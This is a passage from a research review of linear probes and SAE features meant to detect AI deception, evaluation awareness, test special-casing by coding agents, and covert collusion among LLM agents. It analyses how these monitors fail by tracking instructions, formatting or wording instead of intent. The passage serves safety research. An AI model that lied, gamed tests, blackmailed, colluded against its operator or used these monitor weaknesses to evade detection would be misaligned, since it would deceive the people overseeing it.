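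| Recital | Speaks a character's lie as an actor in rehearsal | 87% to 100% |
| Medieval peasant | Completes a fact from a peasant's point of view | 4% for the first probe, 96% for the second |
| Alien | Completes a fact as a visitor to Earth | Below 36% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords a lie from a story | Below 36% |
| Translation | Translates a lie from a story into Spanish | Below 36% |

The high rates make sense given how the probes were trained. When a model obeys an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, it deceives nobody, because the person who gave the instruction knows what to expect. The first probe's "deceptive" training examples were therefore much like wrong answers given on request.

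The lower rates are harder to interpret. In the example for the alien test, the model names Russia as the largest country, which is true, so a probe that detected only falsehoods would not fire either. In the paraphrase test, the model surrounds the reworded lie with ordinary remarks such as "Here's a paraphrased version", and averaging over the response dilutes the lie's effect. The translations are mostly in Spanish, while the probes' training examples were in English. Any of these differences could produce a low false-alarm rate, so a low rate does not show that the probes detected honest intent.

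The tests also contain no real lies told sarcastically or in character. Sarcasm might raise a probe's score on every response while real lies still score highest, in which case a higher threshold for sarcastic text would solve the problem. Testing this would require honest and deceptive examples in the same style. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these probes under these conditions. Within those limits, they show convincingly that an alarm from either probe is poor evidence that the model intends to deceive.

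Another probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows that a probe's name can be only loosely connected to what it measures. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the probe takes the difference between the activations for the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?" Its direction is the reverse of what one would expect, and its creators chose it because of their empirical results.

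### What 2,000 deception probes have in common

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied which training choices matter most for probes of the first type. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the set of facts, the layer, and the tokens used. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

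Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive and not the content of a statement. The second half of that conclusion is well supported, because the model's response in training (for example, "The blue whale is the…") is the same under both instructions. The researchers also leave out the last five tokens to keep the end of the sentence out of the probe's input. The probe therefore cannot use the facts to distinguish the two instructions.

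But the result does not establish intent, because the instruction itself differs between the two versions. A probe that only detected an instruction to lie would also vary mainly with the wording of that instruction. The 70.6% also depends on which options the researchers compared. Their instructions covered a wide range of behaviour, from "Always tell lies" to making up fake sources, while most of their fact sets consisted of short statements. More similar instructions would probably have explained less.

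In the same study, probe performance varied widely between datasets. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of data had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. The probe with the standard instructions averaged 0.689 across the ten. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince a user of something, but only 0.374 on questions about known facts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tended to score lies lower than honest answers.

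MASK provides the comparison missing from the sarcasm tests because its prompts pressure the model to lie, whether or not it does. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and answers a question about known software problems in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about overt lies correctly classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may classify truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, and that the second probe may track whether the statement is correct. If so, neither probe detects deception itself, and the second would also flag an honest mistake.

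Choosing the best instruction pair for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. When they chose one pair in advance using separate examples, the average was 0.721. They also wrote new test sets for 16 types of deception, such as evasion and forgery. The probe trained for a given type beat the standard probe in 12 of the 16 cases, but was among the three best probes in only 8. Some probes did well on many types, which suggests a shared signal. That signal could be deceptive intent or the effect of being told to mislead, since the researchers prompted the model to show each type of deception.

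*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* proposes handling such correlates in the training data. Its probe is trained on simple facts about city locations, Spanish words and chemical symbols, with answers that conflict with the instructions.

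## Matched pairs: changing the strategy while holding the wording fixed

Cue-only and cue-free texts differ in many ways, so a feature may pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the cue. A crossed design gives more control. The researcher varies the property of interest and one surface correlate separately, collects all four combinations, and measures how much each moves the feature.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used this design to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Other researchers had trained probes to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. But test prompts tend to look like benchmark questions, with a fixed template or lettered options, while ordinary prompts look like chat. A probe that detected only this difference in format would therefore separate the prompts as well as one that detected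 evaluation awareness.

### Varying format and context separately

Devbunova took evaluation prompts in benchmark format from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. The casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. To produce deployment prompts in benchmark format, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions. Devbunova used opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue, as casual evaluation prompts.

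One probe was trained in the standard way, on benchmark questions and casual ShareGPT messages, and another was trained on all four sets. Both use the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

| Training data | Evaluation, benchmark format | Evaluation, casual format | Deployment, benchmark format | Deployment, casual format |
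|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (two sets) | 98.8% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Paired (all four sets) | 98.5% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

The effect of format is the difference between cells with the same context. For the standard probe, benchmark format raises the rate by 98.8 points among evaluation prompts and by 94.5 among deployment prompts, an average of about 97. The effect of context is the difference between cells with the same format. This effect is 4.3 points in benchmark format (98.8 − 94.5) and zero in casual format, an average of about 2.

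Changing the context moves the paired probe's rate by 91.3 points in benchmark format and 100 in casual format, an average of about 96. Changing the format moves it by −1.5 and 7.2 points in the two contexts, an average of about 3. Devbunova also had ShareGPT messages rewritten in a formal, academic tone without the benchmark template. The standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so it was responding to the template rather than formality.

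A flaw in the rewriting hid part of this effect at first. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer when it turned a message into a benchmark question. The standard probe classified only 55% to 70% of the rewritten prompts as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. With the earlier figures, the same arithmetic would have given context an average effect of 14 to 22 points instead of 2. The probe reads the last token, which would often be part of a filled-in answer, so these answers could change the activations it used.

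### What the four cells leave open

The standard probe's failure is convincing, but the paired probe's success is weaker evidence than it appears. Devbunova trained it on 80% of the pooled prompts and tested it on the other 20%, so the training and test prompts came from the same four sources. Only the two deployment sets start from ShareGPT messages, so a probe that recognised the topics ShareGPT users ask about would produce the same results. Testing the paired probe on sources not used in training would help rule this out.

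The labels are also debatable. An opening line from a MuTual dialogue contains little to suggest that anyone is testing the model, so classifying it as deployment is not clearly a mistake. A multiple-choice question is real evidence of a test, so a model could infer from the format that someone is testing it. A feature for that belief would then follow format too. The table cannot show whether format affects the probe directly or through such a belief.

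The experiment also used only one model, with 8 billion parameters. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. Models with fewer than 5 billion parameters cited format or artificial-looking details in over 90% of their reasons, while models with about 12 billion parameters did so in about 60%. The reasons a model states may not be its real ones, but the trend is a reason to repeat the crossed design on larger models before generalising.

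Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran Devbunova's prompts through many more models. When they asked the models to judge whether a prompt was a test, the best AUROC was only 0.622. Probes trained on separate data reached 0.63 to 0.75 on ten Gemma models. Using separate training data makes this a fairer test than the paired probe's, but each figure is for the best of 25 to 47 layers. Averaged over layers, the AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.60.

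They also ran a small SAE study on Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, which shows why the cells need separate inspection. Averaged over all the evaluation sets and all the deployment sets, feature 547 was more active on evaluation prompts (23.1 against 15.9), and so was feature 15800 (6.2 against 1.3). The individual sets suggest other explanations:

| Prompts | Feature 547 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 1.6 | 12.3 |
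| MuTual lines | 44.6 | 0.04 |
| ShareGPT messages | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| ShareGPT messages, formal tone | 46.6 | 1.1 |
| ShareGPT messages, benchmark format | 2.7 | 1.7 |

Feature 547 is almost inactive on real benchmark questions. A formal tone more than triples its activity on ShareGPT messages, even though the context stays the same. Feature 15800 responds only to real benchmark questions. The tokens most associated with it include "Statements", so it may track a typical benchmark phrase. Neither pattern fits evaluation awareness. Nayan and colleagues call the study exploratory, and it covers only a few features of one small model.

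### Pairs that differ in only a few words

A researcher can write two versions of each prompt instead of crossing whole datasets. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probes from 16 such pairs. Each pair frames the same task in two ways, for example "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The two prompts match in style, length and topic, and differ only in the words that indicate evaluation. The probe's direction is the average difference in activations between the paired prompts. In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, it separated real chatbot conversations from questions in the MASK honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

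Heidari and colleagues conclude that surface features are unlikely to dominate the probe. The matching prevents style, length and topic from shaping the direction, but the words that distinguish the framings can still shape it. In the example, a search for "evaluator" would also separate the two framings. The direction might represent that word, the idea of an evaluator, or the model's belief that someone is testing it.

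The probe's success on MASK is some evidence that it tracks more than wording. But the MASK questions and the conversations also differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. When they averaged the probe over all tokens in Nemotron3-49B, the model's middle layers separated MASK from the conversations in the opposite direction to the two calibration benchmarks. A feature that tracks whether the model believes it is being tested should keep the same sign across benchmarks.

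Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a probe direction depends on those few words. The experiment paired each of six evaluation framings with each of six deployment framings, keeping the task text the same. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different framings, the similarity fell to 0.37. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the framings, so they may share a concept, but most of the variation was specific to the wording.

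Wording could reverse a conclusion. When Noël changed the deployment framing and kept the evaluation framing fixed, the correlation between probe score and model size across four models went from +0.94 to −0.82. Adding tasks would not have fixed this, because a single task was enough to recover almost the same direction for a given framing. A set of matched pairs therefore needs several wordings of the contrast as well as many tasks.

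*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) proves that when the two members of a matched pair have opposite correct labels, a detector that uses only the information they share cannot exceed 50% accuracy. It must give both members the same answer, so it is right about at most one of them. A detector that does better must be using something that differs between them. The proof does not identify what that is, so a pair is more useful the less its members differ apart from the strategy.

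### Building pairs from an agent's own runs

Restarting an agent from the same point can produce a matched pair, because language models usually choose each token partly at random and the agent may make a different decision. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes how to restart an agent properly by saving its software environment at regular steps, restoring it at a chosen step, supplying the recorded messages and letting the agent continue with a new random seed. The paper checks the method by comparing continuations from the first step with ordinary runs of the task.

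Starting from a shared prefix matters because, as *Thomson* (2026) points out, independent runs diverge before they reach the decision. If a restart is impossible, a successful and a failed attempt at the same task can be paired instead, though the match is looser. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) used a language model to read both attempts in full and locate the decision point in each. In such pairs, the text before the decision differs, and the agent's situation may differ too.

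For the "special-casing the tests" feature, a sensible decision point is just after the agent has read the visible tests and before it writes any code. Both members of the pair then have the same task, instructions and history, so neither task difficulty nor instructions can explain a difference between them. Their activations on the shared text are also identical, because activations depend only on the text so far. The researcher therefore has to measure the feature on new text, in this case the agent's reasoning between the decision point and its first edit.

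The next step is to sample perhaps 50 continuations per task and label each by running its code on slightly changed inputs. Only tasks with both outcomes can supply pairs. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies the same filter, keeping only prompts for which the model sometimes answers yes and sometimes no. The results then apply to tasks on which the agent only sometimes special-cases, and may not hold for tasks on which it always does.

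*Davinci-Tool* (2026) limits randomness to the decision step. After that, the model always picks its most likely token, which makes later differences easier to attribute to the decision. However, an agent in ordinary use may not run this way.

The researcher then pairs each special-cased continuation with a general solution from the same decision point. The two should use similar vocabulary, differ in length by no more than about 10%, and call the same tools in the same order before the first edit. If both also pass the visible tests, their test results cannot explain a difference in the feature. The researcher should choose the pairs without looking at the feature's values and take only one pair per task so that the results are independent.

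A text classifier should then be unable to tell which member special-cased. Two classifiers are worth trying, one trained on ordinary episodes and one on the pairs themselves, since different cues may matter once the obvious ones match. For the second, both members of a pair must be in the training data or both in the test data. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), splitting pairs across training and test data gave one probe a spurious accuracy of 84.5% and another an accuracy of 21.75%, far below chance.

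If the classifier still succeeds, the researcher can match the pairs more closely, for example by requiring similar classifier scores within each pair. As with single episodes, keeping only the classifier's mistakes would bias the test.

Finally, the researcher compares the feature within each pair. The result depends on which span of tokens the comparison covers. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) uses a record of which parts of the network processed each token to compare alternative actions that a coding agent proposed from the same prefix. Averaged over a whole action, this record mostly reflected the shared context. Short windows at the start of the action or around the decision distinguished the alternatives better. The comparison should therefore include a short window chosen in advance.

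### Text the agent would not have written

Editing produces pairs much faster than sampling. A researcher could insert "I'll store the expected outputs" into the reasoning for a general solution and have a pair in a minute. But the agent never decided to store the outputs, and it may treat the inserted sentence differently from sentences it wrote itself.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, compared inserted and resampled sentences in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. They call a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it after the preceding text, and off-policy otherwise. Off-policy sentences had little effect on how often the model did either. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour.

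In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no effect on the reasoning immediately around them 24.5% of the time, and sentences from the same model's other runs had no effect 27.6% of the time, compared with 11.4% for resampled sentences. Copying the agent's own words from another episode is therefore not enough to make an edit realistic.

The activations may also reflect who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that chat models are more certain of the next token when reading their own earlier responses than when reading another model's. In one experiment, they kept the model and chat format fixed and replaced only the assistant's turns with another model's. The internal representations of certainty and surprise then occupied almost unrelated directions. The gain in certainty was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest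 in those with about 70 billion.

If only the special-cased member of each pair contains an edit, a feature that detects unfamiliar text will look like a strategy feature. Sampling both members avoids the problem. If editing is unavoidable, the researcher can edit both members to a similar extent and add control pairs in which an edit changes the wording but not the strategy. A feature whose activation changes just as much in the control pairs is responding to the editing.

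### Pairs that are too close

Close matching can also remove the difference in strategy. Suppose two continuations contain almost the same reasoning, after which one agent writes a lookup table and the other writes a parser. Both agents may still have been undecided when they finished reasoning. In that case, even a perfect strategy feature would have the same value on both stretches of reasoning, so finding no difference would not be evidence against the feature.

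Further resampling can detect this. The researcher restarts each member at the end of its measured reasoning and samples, say, 24 new continuations. If 20 continuations special-case the tests for one member and 3 do for the other, the agents had already settled on different courses. If the counts are 11 and 10, the difference arose later, and the researcher should drop the pair before looking at the feature. Testing 40 pairs takes 1,920 continuations. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* reports an average of 331 to map a single trajectory, so this is a substantial but not unusual amount of sampling.

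Sometimes the two members of a pair are identical by accident. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* compares pairs of conversations that differ only in the final reply. A 384-token limit cut off the difference in 649 of the 8,000 test pairs, so both inputs were the same. The scoring rule counted each of these ties as an error. Excluding them raises accuracy from the originally reported 56.5% to 61.5%.

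### Forty pairs and a sign test

In an invented example, a researcher has 40 pairs of continuations, each pair from a different coding task. In each pair, one continuation special-cases the tests and the other solves the problem generally. The feature is higher in the special-casing continuation in 27 pairs, lower in 9, and zero in both in the other 4. The text classifier is right about a pair if it gives the special-casing continuation the higher score.

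| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature higher in special-cased member | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| Feature lower in special-cased member | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Tie | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 21 | 19 | 40 |

The sign test asks how often such a lopsided result would occur if each member were equally likely to have the higher value. It leaves out the ties, so 27 of 36 pairs favour the feature. The chance of at least 27 heads in 36 tosses of a fair coin is

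P = Σ C(36, k) / 2³⁶, for k from 27 to 36, ≈ 0.002

Counting equally extreme results in the other direction doubles this probability to about 0.004. The feature is higher in the special-cased member in 75% of the untied pairs, with a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 86%. If each tie counts as one half, the share is 72.5% of all 40 pairs.

The classifier is right in 21 of 40 pairs, which is close to chance, but the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 67%, so it could still have a useful cue. In the 16 untied pairs where the feature and the classifier disagree, the feature is right in 12 and the classifier in 4, which gives a two-sided p of about 0.08. These data show that the feature differs within pairs, but they don't quite show that it beats the classifier. Adding more pairs would do more to settle that question than matching the pairs more closely.

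Forty pairs from eight tasks would contain less information than forty independent pairs, because pairs from the same task tend to agree. To account for this, Sion averages the results within each family of related cases and randomly flips the sign of whole families to see what chance alone would produce. With eight tasks as the families, there are only 256 ways to assign the signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.008.

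Another way to score pairs is to apply a fixed threshold and count a success only when both members are on the correct side. Sion found that the chance rate for this method can be far from 25%. An uninformative detector that always gives the two members opposite answers gets both right half the time. Scoring only which member has the higher value avoids the problem, since chance is then 50%.

Comparing within pairs can also reveal signals that differences between tasks would otherwise obscure. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looks for intermediate values that a model computes while answering a question. In one test on a Qwen model, minimal pairs recovered the value with a score of 0.91, while the best ordinary probe reached 0.19 despite training on up to 5,249 questions.

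For the same reason, a feature can pass the paired test and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose it is slightly higher in the special-cased episode in each of the 40 pairs, but its usual level varies much more from task to task. Ranking all 80 episodes together would then give an AUROC of only about 0.51.

Even if the feature clearly beats a TF-IDF classifier within pairs, it may still be tracking a surface cue. An agent that special-cases may list particular inputs and outputs, such as "17 gives 42", while one writing a general solution describes a rule. The classifier treats each number as a separate word, and numbers learned from one task rarely recur in another, so it could score at chance while the feature only detects lists of examples. Rerunning the classifier with every number replaced by the same placeholder would show whether these lists are the cue.

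## Telling an instruction from a decision

When both members of a matched pair come from the same prompt, the instruction cannot explain the difference between them. In many deception datasets, however, researchers tell the model when to lie and label each example by that instruction, so a probe can detect the instruction instead of the lie. Natarajan and colleagues trained their probes on data of this kind, and *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) used such data to train one of its probes.

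Cleaning the data can make it harder to tell an instruction from a decision. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right or wrong answers to exam questions, then used another model to check that each argument followed its instruction. Filtering like this makes the labels more accurate, but it discards the cases where a model did not carry out its instruction, which are the only cases that could separate the instruction from the behaviour.

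The same problem applies to SAE features. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues used SAEs to show that instructions to deceive significantly shift two models' internal representations. A researcher who picked the features that shifted most might get some that track lying and others that track only the instruction to lie.

### How often "told to lie" and "lied" coincide

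Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for the overlap. Suppose half of the examples carry an honest instruction and half a deceptive one, and the model lies at rates d_honest and d_deceptive. The labels "told to lie" and "lied" then agree on this share of the examples:

½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

For instance, if a model lies in 2 of 100 episodes with the honest instruction and 95 of 100 with the deceptive one, the instruction matches the behavior in 193 of the 200 episodes (96.5%). A detector of the instruction alone would then have an AUROC of about 0.97 for lying. Only the other 7 episodes provide evidence that it detects the instruction rather than the lying.

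Jayabahu also tested probes on responses for which the two labels do not always match. These responses were inserted after an honest or a deceptive instruction, but none could be a lie because none answered the question. The probes still distinguished the two instructions.

Training a probe on cases where the labels differ can help. In Jayabahu's main experiment, a model learns to report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and to give a rival the opposite value. On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer always match, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either one. On rival trials, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, so it detected the required false answer almost perfectly. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for the true bit. However, it had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt contained the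 bit, the probe may have been reading a stored copy.

### Adding agents that decline

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, built a benchmark around the missing cases. It covers secret collusion, in which several AI agents work together towards an outcome that their operator has not approved. In the committee task, three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B discuss a case in public for four rounds and then vote between two options. The evidence supports one option, and the colluders want the other, called the target. Starting in the first, second or third round, each colluder has private instructions to steer the group towards the target unnoticed. Colluders with partners can also exchange private messages. In a second task, a board decides whether to approve a code change with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check.

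The abstract lists 2,500 committee and 1,476 code-review episodes, but the main committee comparison has 2,900, made up of 1,000 collusion attempts and 1,900 episodes without collusion. Some of the 1,900 have no private briefs. In others, agents get a private brief and channel for an honest purpose, or openly favour the target. The most important group is the decliners, who get the same brief and invitation as the colluders, plus a note that they have decided not to collude.

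Mohsin and Rahman separate six variables: whether the agent's context contains the instruction, whether it contains the decline note, whether the agent has a collusive goal, whether it decides to act on that goal, what it writes, and which weights produce its activations. The table lists what each comparison can show. The agents' text can differ in every row.

| Comparison | Other differences | What a high AUROC could reflect |
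|---|---|---|
| Colluders and agents with no brief | Instruction, goal, decision | Any of the three |
| Colluders and decliners | Decline note, goal, decision | Any of the three |
| Colluders and decliners, with the brief and private messages removed | None | Only what the agents wrote |
| Colluders who acted and colluders who did not | Decision | The decision |
| Free choosers who joined and free choosers who refused | Decision | The decision |
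| Agents trained to collude and agents trained on honest replies | Weights, goal, decision | The goal, the decision or another trace of the training text |
| Any episodes scored after the vote | Outcome | The outcome |

The probes read the model's activations at the last token of each public message, and averaging their scores over three middle layers gives each agent one value per message. The tests used scenarios and instruction wordings that were not in the probes' training data.

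### Published detectors and the private brief

In an earlier benchmark, NARCBench, Rose and colleagues reported AUROCs of up to 1.00 for a probe trained on colluders and honest agents. Mohsin and Rahman trained the same kind of probe on their own data. Its AUROC was 0.46 for separating colluders from decliners, no better than guessing, and 0.60 for separating colluders from agents coordinating honestly.

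A second published detector, AcMAS, flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Its code is not public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detection step. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of decliners, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of agents with no brief. The honest coordinators had no instruction to collude, so this detector seems to respond to almost any private brief. Even four simple measurements, such as message length and speaking position, gave an AUROC of 0.883 for separating colluders from agents with no brief, but only 0.542 for separating colluders from decliners.

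Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with the decliners and other lookalikes as negatives. Before the vote, it caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and it separated colluders from decliners with an AUROC of 1.00. Kale and Vishwanath similarly added matched harmless cases to the training data for their prompt-injection probes. In familiar apps, false alarms on harmless text formatted like an attack fell from 98% to 11%.

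The probe's perfect score against decliners may come from detecting the extra note in their prompt or the refusals in their private messages, since either is enough to separate the groups. The note also told the decliners that they had chosen to decline, so they did not really make that choice, and the comparison is partly between two instructions.

To test this, Mohsin and Rahman removed the brief, the note and the private messages, then ran the same public messages through the model again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in the replications, to 0.746 on code review, 0.774 with Qwen3-32B and 0.797 with Mistral-Small-24B. The last two just missed the 0.75 cut-off the researchers had set in advance for a successful replication.

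They conclude that the probe mostly detects the instruction, but colluders and decliners have the same brief, so the brief alone cannot separate them. The fall shows that the separation depended on something in the removed text, which could be the note, the private refusals, or the brief combined with either. A real decision feature might also have failed this test, because without the brief the model is reading a committee discussion with no scheme to join.

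The shortened context is also unlike anything in the probe's training data, which could lower the probe's score for reasons unrelated to collusion. Mohsin and Rahman point out that a different probe, trained on free choices, kept more of its signal after the same cut. This shows that the cut does not remove all the signal a probe can use, but the two probes may not be equally sensitive to unfamiliar input. Training a new probe on the shortened contexts would test this more directly.

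The colluders who never acted provide better evidence. They had the brief but made no private deal and did not vote for the target. The probe still flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% when colluders acted and 5% for decliners. Inactive colluders and decliners behaved similarly, so the gap between 59% and 5% suggests that the probe responds more to the prompt than to the behaviour. The gap between 90% and 59% may partly reflect the decision. These groups depend on automatic labels that nobody checked by hand, and an inactive colluder may have wanted to collude but had no opportunity.

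### When the result gives the answer away

NARCBench scores episodes after the vote and counts collusion as successful when every colluder votes for the target. Votes for the target therefore appear in every successful episode and are rare elsewhere. Mohsin and Rahman show that flagging every episode that contains such a vote, without using a model, gives an AUROC of 0.990.

Before the vote, the rule has no input and catches no attempts. Two language models that judged the public conversation scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Scores taken before the vote still depend on the outcome if the test includes only successful attempts. Mohsin and Rahman therefore score all 1,000 attempts, of which 412 succeeded.

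Early scoring also shows that in 57% of committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier from labels of which option each public message supported. It caught 5% of all attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, but none of the attempts where no colluder argued publicly for the target. The probe trained with decliners caught 77% of those. The classifier is at most an upper bound on what the agents' stated positions can reveal. Mohsin and Rahman call it an upper bound for readers of the public record, but TF-IDF caught 20% of all attempts and one language-model judge caught 25%.

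Even so, the probe's lead over these readers is weak evidence that it has access to decisions, because its input reflects a private brief that the readers never saw. When Mohsin and Rahman gave a TF-IDF classifier the private prompts as well, it caught 49%. The probe caught 86%, which suggests that it detects the brief in unfamiliar wordings better than word counts do.

### Letting the agents choose

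The free choosers get the colluders' brief and invitation, plus a statement that joining the scheme is their own decision. In 900 episodes, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. The probe trained with decliners as negatives separated these groups with an AUROC of 0.86. But on average the refusers scored 2.17 standard deviations above a normal message and the joiners 4.92, so having the brief alone raised the score considerably.

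Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe on the free choices. They counted an agent as a joiner only if it both agreed in private and voted for the target, which 674 agents did. The table compares the two probes.

| Comparison | Trained with decliners as negatives | Trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Free choosers: joined or refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Colluders and decliners, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
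| Colluders and decliners, brief and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The paper's introduction describes 0.73 as the score for joiners against refusers without the instruction, but the results table lists 0.73 for colluders against decliners and 0.98 for joiners against refusers.

Neither figure shows that the probe detects a hidden decision. An agent's private messages are still in its context when it writes in public, and agreeing in private is part of the definition of a joiner. A probe could therefore reach 0.98 by detecting the agent's own earlier "I'll go along". Honest coordinators, who also agree with each other in private, caused this probe's worst false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the probe tracks private agreement more than covert intent.

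The 0.73 score avoids that problem because the private messages are gone. But the weights and the rest of the prompt are the same for both groups, so any difference in activations must come from the public text. The score shows that colluding left a trace in that text that the model could detect by reading it, but it is not evidence of a decision found only in the activations.

The free choices are not randomised either. An agent may join because the target seems harmless or because its partner has already agreed, and a probe could detect those circumstances. Testing on new scenarios prevents the probe from relying on memorised cases, but it could still learn that agents tend to join when the target looks harmless. Restarting agents from a shared point, as in the matched pairs, would come closest to randomisation.

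The free-choice probe is a weak monitor. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 19% of committee attempts, or 45% when trained with extra honest cases. Training on more joiners raised recall only slightly, from 10% with 160 joiners to 14% with all 674.

### Putting the goal in the weights

An agent can also have a collusive goal without any instruction. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one version of Qwen3-14B on colluders' replies, with the brief removed, and another on honest coordinators' replies. They then placed both versions in committees where no prompt mentioned collusion. In a pilot, the version trained on colluders voted for the target 96% of the time, while the honest version and the original model never did.

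The probe trained with decliners separated the collusive version from the honest one with an AUROC of 0.995, and the free-choice probe scored 0.928. Classifiers using the public messages scored 0.762 and 0.807. On 474 messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public, the two probes scored 0.991 and 0.891. Also excluding everything after the first private argument for the target left 133 messages. The first probe scored 0.970 on these, but the free-choice probe scored only 0.668, with an interval that extended down to chance.

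These results rule out that the first probe detects only an instruction in the prompt, but it may be detecting a trace of the training text. Both probes learned from colluders' activations, and the fine-tuned model learned from colluders' replies, so they may all share the colluders' writing style. The honest version controls for the general effects of fine-tuning but not for this style. A third version, trained on honest replies rewritten in the colluders' style, would be a useful control.

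The probe was also not usable as an alarm, despite its high AUROC. At its original threshold, it flagged every episode with the collusive version, but also 21% of episodes with the honest version and 28% with the original model. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive episodes.

### Why the conclusion depends on several comparisons

Each of these comparisons has its own weakness. The decliners have an extra note, removing the brief gives the probe unfamiliar input, the free choices are not randomised, and fine-tuning may leave traces of style. Mohsin and Rahman therefore draw conclusions only where several comparisons agree. The extra note, for example, could explain the perfect score against decliners, but not why the probe flags a model that was never given it.

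Agreement between comparisons is less helpful when they share a weakness, and in all of these comparisons the two groups may write different things. The test on concealed messages protects best against this, but the free-choice probe did poorly on the strictest version of that test.

Mohsin and Rahman interpret the probes as mostly detecting an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, whether it came from a prompt or from training. That explains why inactive colluders set off the alarm and decliners do not. It also fits the result of an intervention in which erasing the probe's direction from colluders' activations reduced successful collusion from 41% to 26%, while the rate was 43% after erasing a random direction. Adding the probe's direction to decliners' activations did not make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman stress that they did not test this interpretation directly.

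The probe also may not generalize to spontaneous collusion. On another group's episodes, where agents began to collude openly without being told to, it scored 0.50 and a bag-of-words classifier scored 0.89.

### Evidence from single models

Studies of deception by a single model point the same way. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles restored the average AUROC to about 0.98 on new styles. Mohsin and Rahman report that Kumar also found the probes respond to a deceptive prompt whether or not the model goes on to deceive. Training on varied styles would not fix that by itself, because the prompt would still predict the label.

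Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies on request with lies that Llama-3.1-70B told without being asked, in scenarios that gave it a reason to deceive. A language model labelled the uninstructed responses by reading them. These are the AUROCs for honest against deceptive responses:

| Training examples | Test examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed responses | Instructed responses | 1.000 |
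| Uninstructed responses | Instructed responses | 0.999 |
| Uninstructed responses | Uninstructed responses | 0.981 |
| Instructed, last token of the prompt | Uninstructed responses | 0.918 |
| Uninstructed, last token of the prompt | Uninstructed, last token of the prompt | 0.604 |

The probe trained on uninstructed lies could not have learned to detect an instruction to lie, but it still identified instructed lies almost perfectly. The two kinds of lies therefore have something in common, which may be wording, since the training labels came from the text.

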